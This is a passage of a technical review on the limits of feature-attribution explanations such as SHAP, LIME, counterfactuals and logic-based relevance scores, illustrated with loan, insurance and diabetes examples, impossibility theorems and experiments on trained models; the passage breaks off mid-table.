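A decision can have many counterfactual explanations. In a model with 12 features that Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained on loan data, one refused applicant had 6 and another had 15. Somebody has to choose which to show, and the applicant may never learn about the one that would have been easiest for her to act on. A decision may also have no counterfactual explanation, if none of the possible replacements changes it.

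The explanations also depend on the replacement values. Those 6 and 15 explanations came from replacing features with their averages, and for both applicants a high loan amount was enough to explain the refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced each feature with the value predicted from the applicant's other features by a regression fitted only to applicants the system would approve. This left each applicant with one explanation, a low income. The loan amount no longer appeared because similar approved applicants asked for about as much. Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, since an investor and an applicant may want different comparisons. It also lets a lender influence which reasons an applicant gets without changing anything about the decision.

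With numerical features, the result also depends on how the search measures the size of a change. Mothilal and Tan consider a model that gives a positive decision if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, where both features range from 0 to 1 and start at 1. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 reverses the decision, and so does lowering x₂ to 0.49. A search for the smallest total change would lower x₁, but one that gave much less weight to changes in x₂ would lower x₂.

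Some search methods start from a random point, so they can return different counterfactuals each time they run. LIME's results can also vary between runs, but a counterfactual is much easier to check than a LIME coefficient. Anyone with access to the model can make the change it describes and see whether the decision is different.

A list of counterfactual explanations may also be a poor guide to changing several features at once. In the example where all three features are pivotal, changing either A₁ or A₃ alters the decision. Each counterfactual is correct on its own, but making both changes leaves only A₂, and the decision is positive again. This cannot happen in the loan model, because each feature there always pushes the decision in the same direction.

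### Importance and favourability as separate numbers

A₃'s Shapley value was zero because positive and negative effects cancelled. A feature can also get zero just because its value is average. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) considers the model 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the person being explained has 0.5 on all of them. That person's SHAP values are all zero, although the model gives x₁ four times the weight of x₄. Software that estimated these values by sampling returned small numbers around zero whose signs changed at random between runs.

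Främling compares this with a student's average grade. A course's credits determine how much it counts, and the grade shows how well she did in it. Neither depends on other students. A course has a positive or negative "influence" only once someone chooses a group of students to compare her with. He argues that LIME and SHAP report influence, which mixes how much a feature counts with how good the person's value for that feature is.

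His alternative, Contextual Importance and Utility, keeps these apart. Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, define the two numbers by varying one feature over its whole range while the others stay fixed:

importance = (Cmax − Cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

utility = (out − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Cmin and Cmax are the lowest and highest outputs that varying the feature can produce. Absmin and absmax are the lowest and highest outputs the model can produce, and out is the current output. Importance here means how far the feature could move the output, not the size of its attribution. Utility is 1 when the feature has its most favourable value and 0 when it has its least favourable.

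One worked example is a hat-shaped function of two features, with outputs from −0.217 to 1 and a current output of 0.128. Varying x₁ can move the output between −0.217 and 0.664, so its importance is 0.724 and its utility is 0.392. Varying x₂ can move it only between −0.091 and 0.128, so its importance is 0.18 and its utility is 1.

Främling and colleagues also define an influence that combines the two numbers, so that they can compare their method with LIME and SHAP:

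influence = 2 × importance × (utility − 0.5)

This gives −0.16 for x₁ and +0.18 for x₂. The sizes are almost equal, although x₁ could move the output four times as far. A reader who saw only the influences might expect that changing x₂ could improve the output at least as much as changing x₁, but x₂ is already at its best value.

Främling's argument is exactly right for SHAP and a linear model, because each SHAP value is a feature's weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Whether it holds for LIME depends on the settings. If the user switches binning off, LIME's coefficients for a linear model estimate the weights.

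For the approved loan applicant, whose score is 0.6 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.8, the method gives these results:

| Feature | Importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.4 | 1 |
| Large debt | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clean history | 0.2 | 1 |

Income and debt are still equally important, but their utilities show that her income is at the best possible value for her score and her debt is at the worst. These numbers do not depend on how common large debts are among other applicants.

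The method can also take the decision as the output. Under "and", A₁ and A₂ then each have an importance of 1. Under "or", each has an importance of 0, because varying one alone changes nothing. The definition allows sets of features, and the pair {A₁, A₂} has an importance of 1 under both rules. A user who checked only single features under "or" would think neither mattered.

Utility does not show which way to move a feature. In the U-shaped example, people at −2 and 2 both have a utility of 1 for X₁, but only an increase could lower the output for the person at −2, and only a decrease could lower it for the person at 2. Importance depends entirely on the most extreme outputs, which may come from combinations of values that never occur. Främling acknowledges this and leaves it to further research. He has worked on the method since the 1990s and led both of these comparisons with LIME and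 SHAP.

### A feature that only helps the model interpret another

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct a case in which the attribution describes the model correctly and can still mislead a reader. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether she has diabetes, but she has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified world, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

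glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates is the amount she ate, diabetes is 1 or 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The size of the breakfast has no connection with whether someone has diabetes.

The best possible model calculates the probability of diabetes as

1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3)))

For a patient with a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 96% if she ate 20 units of carbohydrates at breakfast and 3% if she ate 60. The bigger breakfast is enough to explain the high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Statisticians call a feature like carbohydrate intake a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

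The conditional SHAP value for carbohydrates averages their effect on the predicted chance of diabetes over the two orders in which we could learn the features. If we learn what the patient ate before we know her glucose reading, the prediction doesn't change. If we already know the glucose reading, which by itself implies a 7% chance of diabetes, learning that she ate 60 units lowers the chance to 3%. The SHAP value is therefore about −0.02. If she ate 20 units, the SHAP value is +0.44. Across many patients, higher carbohydrate intake goes with lower SHAP values, so a reader could conclude that carbohydrates protect people from diabetes.

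None of the earlier remedies helps here. The sign is correct, and changing the carbohydrate field and rerunning the model would lower the prediction. The mistake is to assume that what is true of the model is also true of the disease.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value called cc-Shapley, for causal context. When it measures what a feature adds to others that are already known, it treats those others as if someone had set them by hand:

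E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Here Y is the real outcome, Xⱼ is the feature, S is the set of features already known, and do(S) means that someone has fixed their values. A fixed glucose reading contains no information about breakfast or diabetes. Learning about breakfast then adds nothing, whether before or after the glucose reading, so carbohydrates get zero. In a second constructed example, a high body mass index makes diabetes more likely but gets negative Shapley values. Its cc-Shapley values are correctly positive.

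The user has to know which variables cause which, or estimate this from the data under further assumptions. The values no longer satisfy completeness, and they describe the outcome rather than a particular model. A value of zero for carbohydrates would mislead a patient who asked why the model had given her only a 3% chance of diabetes, because the model would have given her 96% if the form had recorded a smaller breakfast.

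## What has been proved about the limits of attributions

Each constructed case concerns a single model, which somebody may have chosen because attributions describe it badly. Several theorems cover whole classes of models. The best known is about whether a reader can tell from a feature's attribution which way the output would move if the feature changed.

### Reading an attribution as a statistical test

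Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat reading an attribution as hypothesis testing. The reader wants to know how the model behaves near a person's current value of a feature. The two hypotheses might be that the output rises or falls as the feature increases near that value. The reader sees the attributions but not the model, and uses some rule to choose between the hypotheses.

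The rule is a function h that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good it is:

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h over all models that satisfy the first hypothesis

sensitivity = the lowest value of h over all models that satisfy the second hypothesis

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for rejecting the first hypothesis based on attributions is better than guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough. A reader who ignores the attributions and rejects the hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two numbers add up to 1 however often she rejects it, so a rule is better than guessing only if its total is above 1.

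Linearity here requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depend only on that feature's function and background distribution. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP are both complete and linear. The paper leaves the conditional version of SHAP to future work, and the theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients are not complete.

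The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature varies around the person's value, and some of the background lies outside the neighborhood she is asking about. Yes/no features do not satisfy this, because they have no values further away. Second, the class of possible models includes some that behave in the hypothesized ways inside the neighborhood and follow straight lines outside it. Large enough neural networks made of ReLU units, a common type that computes piecewise linear functions, satisfy this.

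### Opposite models with the same attribution

The proof holds the model's behavior near the person fixed and changes its behavior further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Suppose a lender scores applicants only on their years in their current job. One applicant has 5 years and a score of 0.5. Half of the people in the background data also have 5 years, and the other half have 10. Her attribution is her score minus the average score, so it depends on the score the model gives people with 10 years.

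| Effect of another year, between 4 and 6 years | Score at 5 years | Score at 10 years | Average score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Beyond 6 years, each model follows a straight line to its score at 10 years. A reader who sees an attribution of +0.1 cannot tell whether another year in the job would help or hurt the applicant. If readers answer "help" 70% of the time when they see +0.1, they will be right 70% of the time about the model in the first row and 30% of the time about the model in the second. The two figures add up to 100% however often they answer "help".

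The general proof works in the same way. The average output changes in proportion to the slope of the line outside the neighborhood, so some slope produces the required attribution. For several features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and linearity keeps their attributions separate. So for any behaviour near the person and any attribution, some model has both.

This includes an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that study, because removing a criterion is a yes/no change. But the inference is still unsafe, because effects that cancel can also produce a Shapley value of zero, as they did for the pivotal feature in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' third example.

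Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP satisfies both. The problem the theorem identifies is that satisfying both doesn't help with the reader's question. Other impossibility results do show conflicts between desirable properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete (here a property of rankings, not the adding-up property). Averaging over several models gives a stable ranking, but it leaves correlated features tied.

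Hidde Fokkema and co-authors proved another clash, between attributions that vary continuously and attributions that show people how to change a decision. Suppose a model refuses only people in the middle of a range. Someone just below the midpoint should move down and someone just above it should move up, so a useful attribution has to switch direction between them. A continuous method cannot switch abruptly, so it fails for people near the midpoint. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is broader in that it applies to every person, not just those near such a point.

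### Worst cases and averages

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so one pair of models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour is enough to prove the theorem. The lender's model might come from a family in which positive attributions usually go with rising scores, and a reader could then do better than guessing most of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical tests have to meet the same standard, since a test at the 5% level must keep its error rate for every case that satisfies the null hypothesis. This is a good defence of the standard, but it does not tell us how often attributions mislead people. The objection that these are worst cases is therefore correct, although anyone who relies on it needs to know something about the model besides the attribution.

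To get an average, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a very simple family of models with one feature:

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where n is at least 2 and the person has x = 1. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and ask how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs. Their answer is between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the background average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

Suppose n = 2 and x is −1 for three people in ten, 1 for another three, and 0 for the other four. The background then has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. If a = 1, the output is 2 for the people at x = −1 and 0 for everyone else, so the average output is 0.6. A person at x = 1 therefore has an attribution of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so a small increase in x would raise her output.

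For other values of a, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1.

| a | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1 | No |
| 2 | −0.2 | +3 | No |
| 3 | +0.2 | +5 | Yes |

The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for about 30% of draws. For a linear model, a reader can correct the sign by dividing the attribution by the person's distance from the mean, but that distance is +1 here, so the division leaves the attribution unchanged.

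The 30% figure depends heavily on the background. The proof assumes a background mean of zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With a mean of 0.75 and the same mean square, the attribution becomes 0.4a − 0.25, and the signs disagree for only about 4% of draws. Most people in that background are close to x = 1, so comparing the person with them is more like measuring the effect of a small change.

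Neither figure is an estimate for real models, because nobody trains a model by drawing *a* from a normal distribution. The proposition does rule out the claim that attributions have the wrong sign only for elaborate models built to produce misleading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on trained networks are better evidence about practice, and in them SHAP and integrated gradients mostly performed close to guessing.

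### Models simple enough to escape

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because dividing a feature's SHAP value by the person's value for that feature minus its mean gives the feature's slope, unless that difference is zero.

A single explanation can mislead even when the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of each feature, because the models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are additive. Additive models are often said to be safe for attributions, and this is largely right when several explanations are compared. In an additive model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is that feature's function minus its average, so the difference between two people's SHAP values is exactly the difference that the feature makes to their scores. In the first model in the table of job lengths, someone with 6 years has a SHAP value of +0.2 and someone with 5 years has +0.1,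 so the sixth year adds 0.1. If features interact, the difference may also reflect the two people's other features.

### Gradients and direct tests

The gradient at the person's own values depends only on how the model behaves near those values. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can reliably distinguish a model that responds to the feature from one that barely does, while a complete and linear attribution cannot.

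How small the change must be for the gradient to give the right answer depends on the model. If a = 0.6 in the family above, the slope at x = 1 is +0.2, which suggests that lowering x would lower the output. It does at first, but lowering x by more than a third raises the output above its starting point. The closer a is to 0.5, the smaller the change must be. Bilodeau and colleagues' proposition uses one size of change for a whole class of models, which works only if there is a limit on how sharply those models can curve. With such a limit, gradients are a sound way to answer questions about very small changes, but someone asking about a raise of several thousand dollars is usually not asking about such a small change.

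Changing a feature and rerunning the model directly tests whether the feature affects the output. Suppose we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by at least 0.01, and the model's slope never exceeds 1. If such a change occurs, the feature must move at least 0.01 to produce it, so the output differs from its present value over at least a fifth of the range. A dozen runs at random points in the range therefore have a 93% chance of finding a change, and any change they find is a real effect.

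The number of runs needed rises steeply if features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar search over ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect at least 90% of the time. They also note that their result still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients when slopes are limited, as long as the limit allows the lines used in their proof.

### How much an explanation rules out

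In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study the more general question of how much any explanation of one prediction can reveal about the model. They start with the class of models that the reader considers possible. Learning the prediction rules out every model that would have given a different one, and learning the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex class of models than the prediction alone does.

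They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random noise. Pick n random inputs x₁ to xₙ and give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The Rademacher complexity of a class F is

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where E is the average over the inputs and the coin tosses. A class that can match almost any labels has a high complexity, and a class containing a single model has a complexity of zero.

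For linear models, the prediction and the gradient together identify the model exactly, so the gradient is informative. Günther and colleagues then allow tiny ripples around the straight line. The gradient at a point now depends on the ripple there, which may be unrelated to the overall trend. In the proof, they take the model that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the person until its gradient matches the one in the explanation. The outputs at the random inputs do not change, so the class of models can fit noise as well as before, and the gradient is uninformative by this standard.

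Similar results have been proved for other explanations, including anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers a range of inputs around the person's own, together with the share of those inputs that get the same output.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
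| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | A shallow decision tree |
| Anchor | Any decision tree | A shallow decision tree |

The result for SHAP concerns the interventional version and assumes that there is no estimation error, so better estimators would not change it.

An explanation can fail this test and still be useful. A refused applicant who learns that he would have got the loan with a permanent contract has an answer to his question about the contract. But the explanation reveals the model's output at only one other point, and a rich class of models can still fit random labels elsewhere as well as before. Günther and colleagues have proved that such explanations do not support conclusions about other cases, but they go too far when they call current local explanations meaningless unless the developer vouches that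 the model is simple or the explanation is stable. The test is also lenient, since it counts any reduction in complexity as informative, however small.

They suggest that a developer could disclose a limit on the model's depth or steepness, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the person. Either would help show the direction of a feature's effect. If a lender guaranteed that the score never fell as income rose, an applicant would know without an attribution that a higher income couldn't hurt her.

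### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-authors have argued that SHAP can be wrong about a feature's importance as well as its direction. They judge SHAP by a logical standard based on sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at the person's values guarantees her output, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva extends this standard to numerical outputs by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

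Relevance is closely related to counterfactual explanations. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of features that could change the output if they could take any values.

The simplest example, from *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), has two yes/no features. We can turn its outputs into insurance prices. Members of a scheme pay £100 a month. Other people pay £120 if they drive to work and £40 if they don't. All four combinations of membership and driving are equally common. The customer is a member who drives.

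| What we know about her | Expected price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | £90 |
| She is a member | £100 |
| She drives | £110 |
| Both | £100 |

Membership is sufficient by itself, because every member pays £100. It is the only minimal sufficient set, so driving is irrelevant. Learning that she is a member raises the expected price by £10 if it comes first and lowers it by £10 if it comes after driving, so membership's SHAP value is zero. Driving adds £20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +£10. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to driving, even though it makes no difference to what she pays.

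*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews other examples. In one of them, a classifier with three features, the feature that settles the prediction gets an attribution of 0, while the two irrelevant features get 0.083 and −0.5.

The ranking can be wrong even without the carefully chosen outputs that an exact zero requires. If non-members who don't drive paid £60 instead of £40, membership would get −£2.50 and driving +£7.50. Driving ranks first whenever that price is below £80.

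Critics could also object that SHAP treats class labels as quantities in several of these examples, which are classifiers. Marques-Silva and colleagues replied with a model that has numerical inputs and outputs. The 2026 overview adds a model whose output has no sudden jumps. In both models, SHAP again assigns zero to the feature that settles the prediction.

These examples prove that the problem can occur in many types of model, but not that it is common. They also test SHAP for something it does not measure. SHAP accounts for the £10 difference between the customer's price and the average, and someone who knew only that she drove would expect her to pay more than average. SHAP will mislead a reader who takes "importance" to mean "what determines her price" rather than "what would change our expectation of her price".

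Part of the problem goes away if SHAP explains whether a customer pays £100, coded 1 or 0, instead of how much she pays. Membership then gets 1/2 and driving gets 0. But an irrelevant feature can still get a nonzero value when the output is 1 or 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-bit model returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. For the input (1, 0), the first bit is sufficient and the second is irrelevant, but their SHAP values are 3/8 and −1/8.

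### The replacement value function

Marques-Silva and his co-authors keep the Shapley value but change the value function. Instead of the expected output, the value of a set S is

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise

In the insurance example, membership gets 1 and driving gets 0. For the two-bit model at (1, 0), the first bit gets 1 and the second gets 0.

With this value function, a feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. If adding a feature makes an insufficient set sufficient, the enlarged set must contain a minimal sufficient set that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore never adds anything. A relevant feature adds 1 whenever it is the last to join one of its minimal sufficient sets. Its average contribution is positive, because adding a feature never lowers the value.

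Létoffé and colleagues list two further requirements that the new value function meets. The scores should depend only on which outputs count as the same as the person's, not on the numerical values of the others, and the method should also work when the outputs are categories without numerical values. Changing the £40 price to £60 would not affect the new scores.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient means considering every possible input that shares the person's values on those features, which is too slow for complicated models. The 2025 paper therefore checks only a sample of cases. It counts a set as sufficient if every sampled case that matches the person on those features also has the same output. Its software, nuSHAP, combines this check with an older method that estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features. A set can look sufficient only because the sample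 contains no counterexample, so the guarantee about relevance applies to the sample and not to the model.

Létoffé and colleagues compare nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular data sets and a set of handwritten digits. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the top five features, with most weight on the first few. Average agreement was 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers, but only 0.05 to 0.08 for an insurance data set and 0 for the digits. They describe the results overall as showing essentially no correlation, which is too strong given the iris result. Low agreement does show that the choice of value function matters in practice, but not which ranking is better.

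They also conclude that the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP should be reassessed. Reassessment makes sense for a paper that used SHAP values to decide which features determined a prediction. The need is less clear for a paper that used them to explain why a prediction departed from the average, because relevance does not measure such departures.

The new scores have gaps of their own. The table compares them with the Shapley values of the decision for the approved loan applicant.

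| Feature | Shapley value of the decision | Score with the new value function | Pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +1/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Large debt | −1/6 | 0 | No |
| Clean history | +1/3 | 1/2 | Yes |

The zero for debt is correct for her case, but the score no longer shows that debt counts against her. Scores of this kind cannot be negative, so they cannot show whether a feature helped or hurt.

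The new scores don't reliably identify pivotal features either. An applicant with a high income, no large debt and a clean history has three minimal sufficient sets, one for each pair of features. Each feature gets 1/3, but none is pivotal, because she could lose any one of the three and still get the loan. When a rule has two features and both are 1, each gets 1/2 whether the rule is "or" or "and", so the scores can't be used to tell the two rules apart.

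People dispute whether importance should mean relevance at all, because sufficiency doesn't depend on how likely the other inputs are. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a clean history, except those with one particular combination of 20 other yes/no facts. An applicant with a clean history matches that combination on all but two of the facts. To guarantee her approval, we have to fix her history and at least one of those two facts. This has the same structure as the glove market, with her history as the only right glove and the two facts as left gloves, so her history gets 2/3 and the two facts get 1/6 each. If all combinations are equally common, only about one in a million people with a clean history falls under the exception, and SHAP would give each of the two facts about 0.002. An auditor who needs a guarantee about this applicant has reason to prefer the 1/6, but the 0.002 is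 more useful for learning what usually decides these loans.

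## Experiments on trained models

The theorems show that attributions can mislead readers about some models in a large class, but training might rarely produce such models. To check whether it does, researchers have trained ordinary models, mostly on real data, and compared the attributions with what the models do when an input changes.

### Guessing a feature's direction from its attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard data sets. Five were tables of data on wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, images of clothing, and small colour photographs. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test inputs. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%.

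The researchers asked two questions about each numerical feature of each input. The first was whether raising the feature would increase the network's output more than lowering it would. To find the correct answer, they made 20 copies of the input, varying the feature from 10% of its range below its original value to 10% above, and compared the average output for the higher values with the average for the lower ones. The second was whether the network was sensitive to the feature. They counted it as sensitive if its output varied more across the copies than it did in 80% of a comparison group.

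They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution alone. For direction, they answered "raise" if the attribution was above a threshold. For sensitivity, they answered "yes" if its absolute value was above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds and recorded how often the rule gave a positive answer when the correct answer was positive and when it was negative. If those two rates are equal, the rule is no better than guessing.

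| Method | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost all tests | Close to guessing |
| Integrated gradients | Often close to guessing, depending on the baseline | Close to guessing |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing in some tests, no better in others | Close to guessing |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. The version of LIME in this experiment works similarly. It samples close to the input and does not use bins, so its coefficients approximate slopes. The default LIME software might do worse.

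These results are averages over many networks and inputs, so they partly answer the objection that the theorem covers only worst cases. But the rule for direction ignores the person's own feature value, which a reader often knows.

In the earlier example, each year in a job adds 2 points to a credit score. The rule with a threshold of zero is right about the person with 7 years but wrong about the person with 3, who is below the average. A reader who also knew the average and each person's value would get both right. The experiment shows that people should not read the direction of effect from the attribution alone, but it does not show that a reader with this extra information would do as badly.

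The same arithmetic may explain why integrated gradients usually did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value instead of its average. Nobody is below the lowest value, so in a linear model the attribution always has the same sign as the slope. If the shortest time in a job is zero years, the two people get attributions of +6 and +14. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that even the better baseline often did little better than guessing, and that nobody can know in advance which baseline will suit a task.

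The test of sensitivity depends only on the size of the attribution, so ignoring the person's value is a weaker explanation for SHAP's poor results there. In a linear model, steeper slopes tend to produce larger attributions, yet SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost all the tests of both kinds. The results were similar when Bilodeau and colleagues changed the feature by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of its range. With smaller changes, some outputs did not change at all because of rounding in the computer.

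The image results are harder to apply to ordinary uses of attributions, because each pixel counted as a feature and people rarely want to know whether to brighten a single pixel. For SHAP, the software also hid pixels in groups, because there were too many to hide one at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tables because networks trained on tables can be quite simple.

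### Whether changing a top-ranked feature changes the decision

Two earlier experiments compared attributions with counterfactual explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used 71,938 three-year loans from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the loans to predict default, and simulated a lender who refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 23%. They calculated SHAP values for the decision rather than the estimated risk, so any mismatch with the counterfactual explanations is not due to the two methods explaining different outputs.

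Four refused applicants illustrate the results, and the loan amount has the highest SHAP value for all of them. The first and fourth applicants also have the same top-ranked features, but some of the changes that would have got them their loans differ. An average loan amount would have been enough for both, and this is the only counterfactual explanation they share. An average income would also have been enough for the fourth applicant, but the first would have needed a second change with it, such as a longer credit history or a better credit score.

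Part of the difference arises because replacing income with the average raised the fourth applicant's income by $15,065 and the first applicant's by $9,065. The SHAP ranking does not include these amounts.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then limited the fourth applicant's explanation to the loan amount and income. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either was enough to get the loan. When they lowered the acceptable risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant had to change both, but the SHAP values stayed at 0.5. This happened even though the model only computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability.

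Two more case studies apply counterfactual explanations to a marketing model with 10,822 features and to systems that combine several models. The loan study shows that real cases like the constructed examples exist, but four applicants are too few to show how common such cases are.

Mothilal and Tan measured this more systematically on census records with incomes, Lending Club loans and German credit applications. For 200 inputs from each data set, they took one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and ran a program that searches for counterfactuals. To measure necessity, they let the program change only that feature. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let the program change everything else. They used two search programs, including DiCE, which looks for a varied set of counterfactuals.

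In the German data, which has 20 features, none of the top three features scored above 50% for necessity, and many scores were below 30%. The other 17 features together scored almost 100%. The census data showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This comparison favors the lower-ranked features, because the program could change 17 of them at once but only one of the top three. The low scores for single features are more informative, because they show that a reader who takes "most important" to mean "would change the decision" will often be wrong.

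The rankings were still informative, because higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity scores. The one exception was the feature LIME ranked second in the census data, usually education.

The loan data had one dominant feature, a grade with seven levels that the lending company gave each loan. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and Tan asked for one counterfactual per input, changing only LIME's top feature almost always produced one. The share of requested counterfactuals found this way fell as they asked for more, up to eight. Some of this fall is automatic, because the grade has only six other values, so changing it alone can produce at most six of eight counterfactuals, or 75%. The results for a single counterfactual are therefore easier to interpret.

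Sufficiency scores were close to zero in the census and German data. Even the loan grade scored below 20% with DiCE. The other program gave higher scores for the loans when it had to find several different counterfactuals, but only because it often failed to find them, and the measure counts these failures as evidence of sufficiency. Low scores are not surprising, since a single feature rarely guarantees an outcome when all the others can change.

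### When two methods disagree

People sometimes run a second attribution method to check the first. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using measures that Krishna and co-authors proposed in 2022. Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both methods' lists of top features. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only the shared features whose attributions have the same sign in both.

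Two methods can rank features in the same order but give every feature the opposite sign. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 2b + c, and a person is one unit below average on all three features.

| Feature | SHAP value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| a | −3 | +3 |
| b | −2 | +2 |
| c | −1 | +1 |

Feature agreement and rank agreement are both 100%, but sign agreement is zero. The signs differ because a SHAP value compares the person with the average, while the gradient gives the direction of effect. With the same model, the signs would all agree for someone one unit above the average on each feature. Sign agreement can therefore be low even when both methods are correct, as here, and readers cannot rely on the direction just because rank agreement is high.

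Mothilal and Tan found that LIME and SHAP gave features similar average importance on the census and loan data, which each have only eight features. The two methods agreed less on the German data. Even in the census data, they often ranked features differently for individual inputs. LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race, occupation and type of employer higher. Someone checking the model for discrimination might therefore focus on sex or on race, depending on which method they used.

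The differences were larger for a model that predicted hospital admissions from more than 200 features. LIME gave the most importance to patients' main complaints, SHAP gave the most to demographic information, and a ranking based on how often DiCE changed each feature put triage information first. LIME's ranking was also a poor guide to necessity here, because changing the feature it ranked third produced more counterfactuals than changing the one it ranked first.

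Rankings based on counterfactuals are not a reliable standard for judging other rankings. In the German data, LIME gave average ranks of 13th and 18th to the two features that came top with DiCE in 98% of cases. DiCE is designed to give varied answers, so it changes features that a search for the smallest change might leave alone. The simpler search program agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE.

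Ayad and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including three versions of SHAP, to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On a census data set with 11 features, most of the methods shared at least 90% of their top ten features. This overlap doesn't show that the methods agree, because any two lists of ten drawn from 11 features must share at least nine.

The German credit data had 23 features, which leaves more room for disagreement. LIME shared six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods, while two random lists would share four or five. The SHAP methods all had the same top ten, and two of them agreed on the rank of seven features. This agreement suggests that the estimates are reliable, but the SHAP methods all use the same definition of importance, so it is not independent evidence that the definition suits the reader's question.

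### Tests with a known answer

Researchers also create data with a known relationship between the features and the output, because comparing methods with each other cannot show which is right. Ayad and colleagues made 24 such data sets, each with two features, and varied the amounts of noise and correlation. In half, the output followed an "exclusive or" rule, which gives 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds. In the other half, it depended only on the first feature.

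The correct importance was set at one half for each feature under "exclusive or", because nobody can predict the output without knowing both. No method matched the correct values on average, and most gave the first feature more importance than the second.

Some of that difference may not be an error. Suppose the first input is 1 half the time and the second is 1 nine times in ten. The average output is then 0.5, and the output for (1, 1) is 0.

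| What we know | Expected output |
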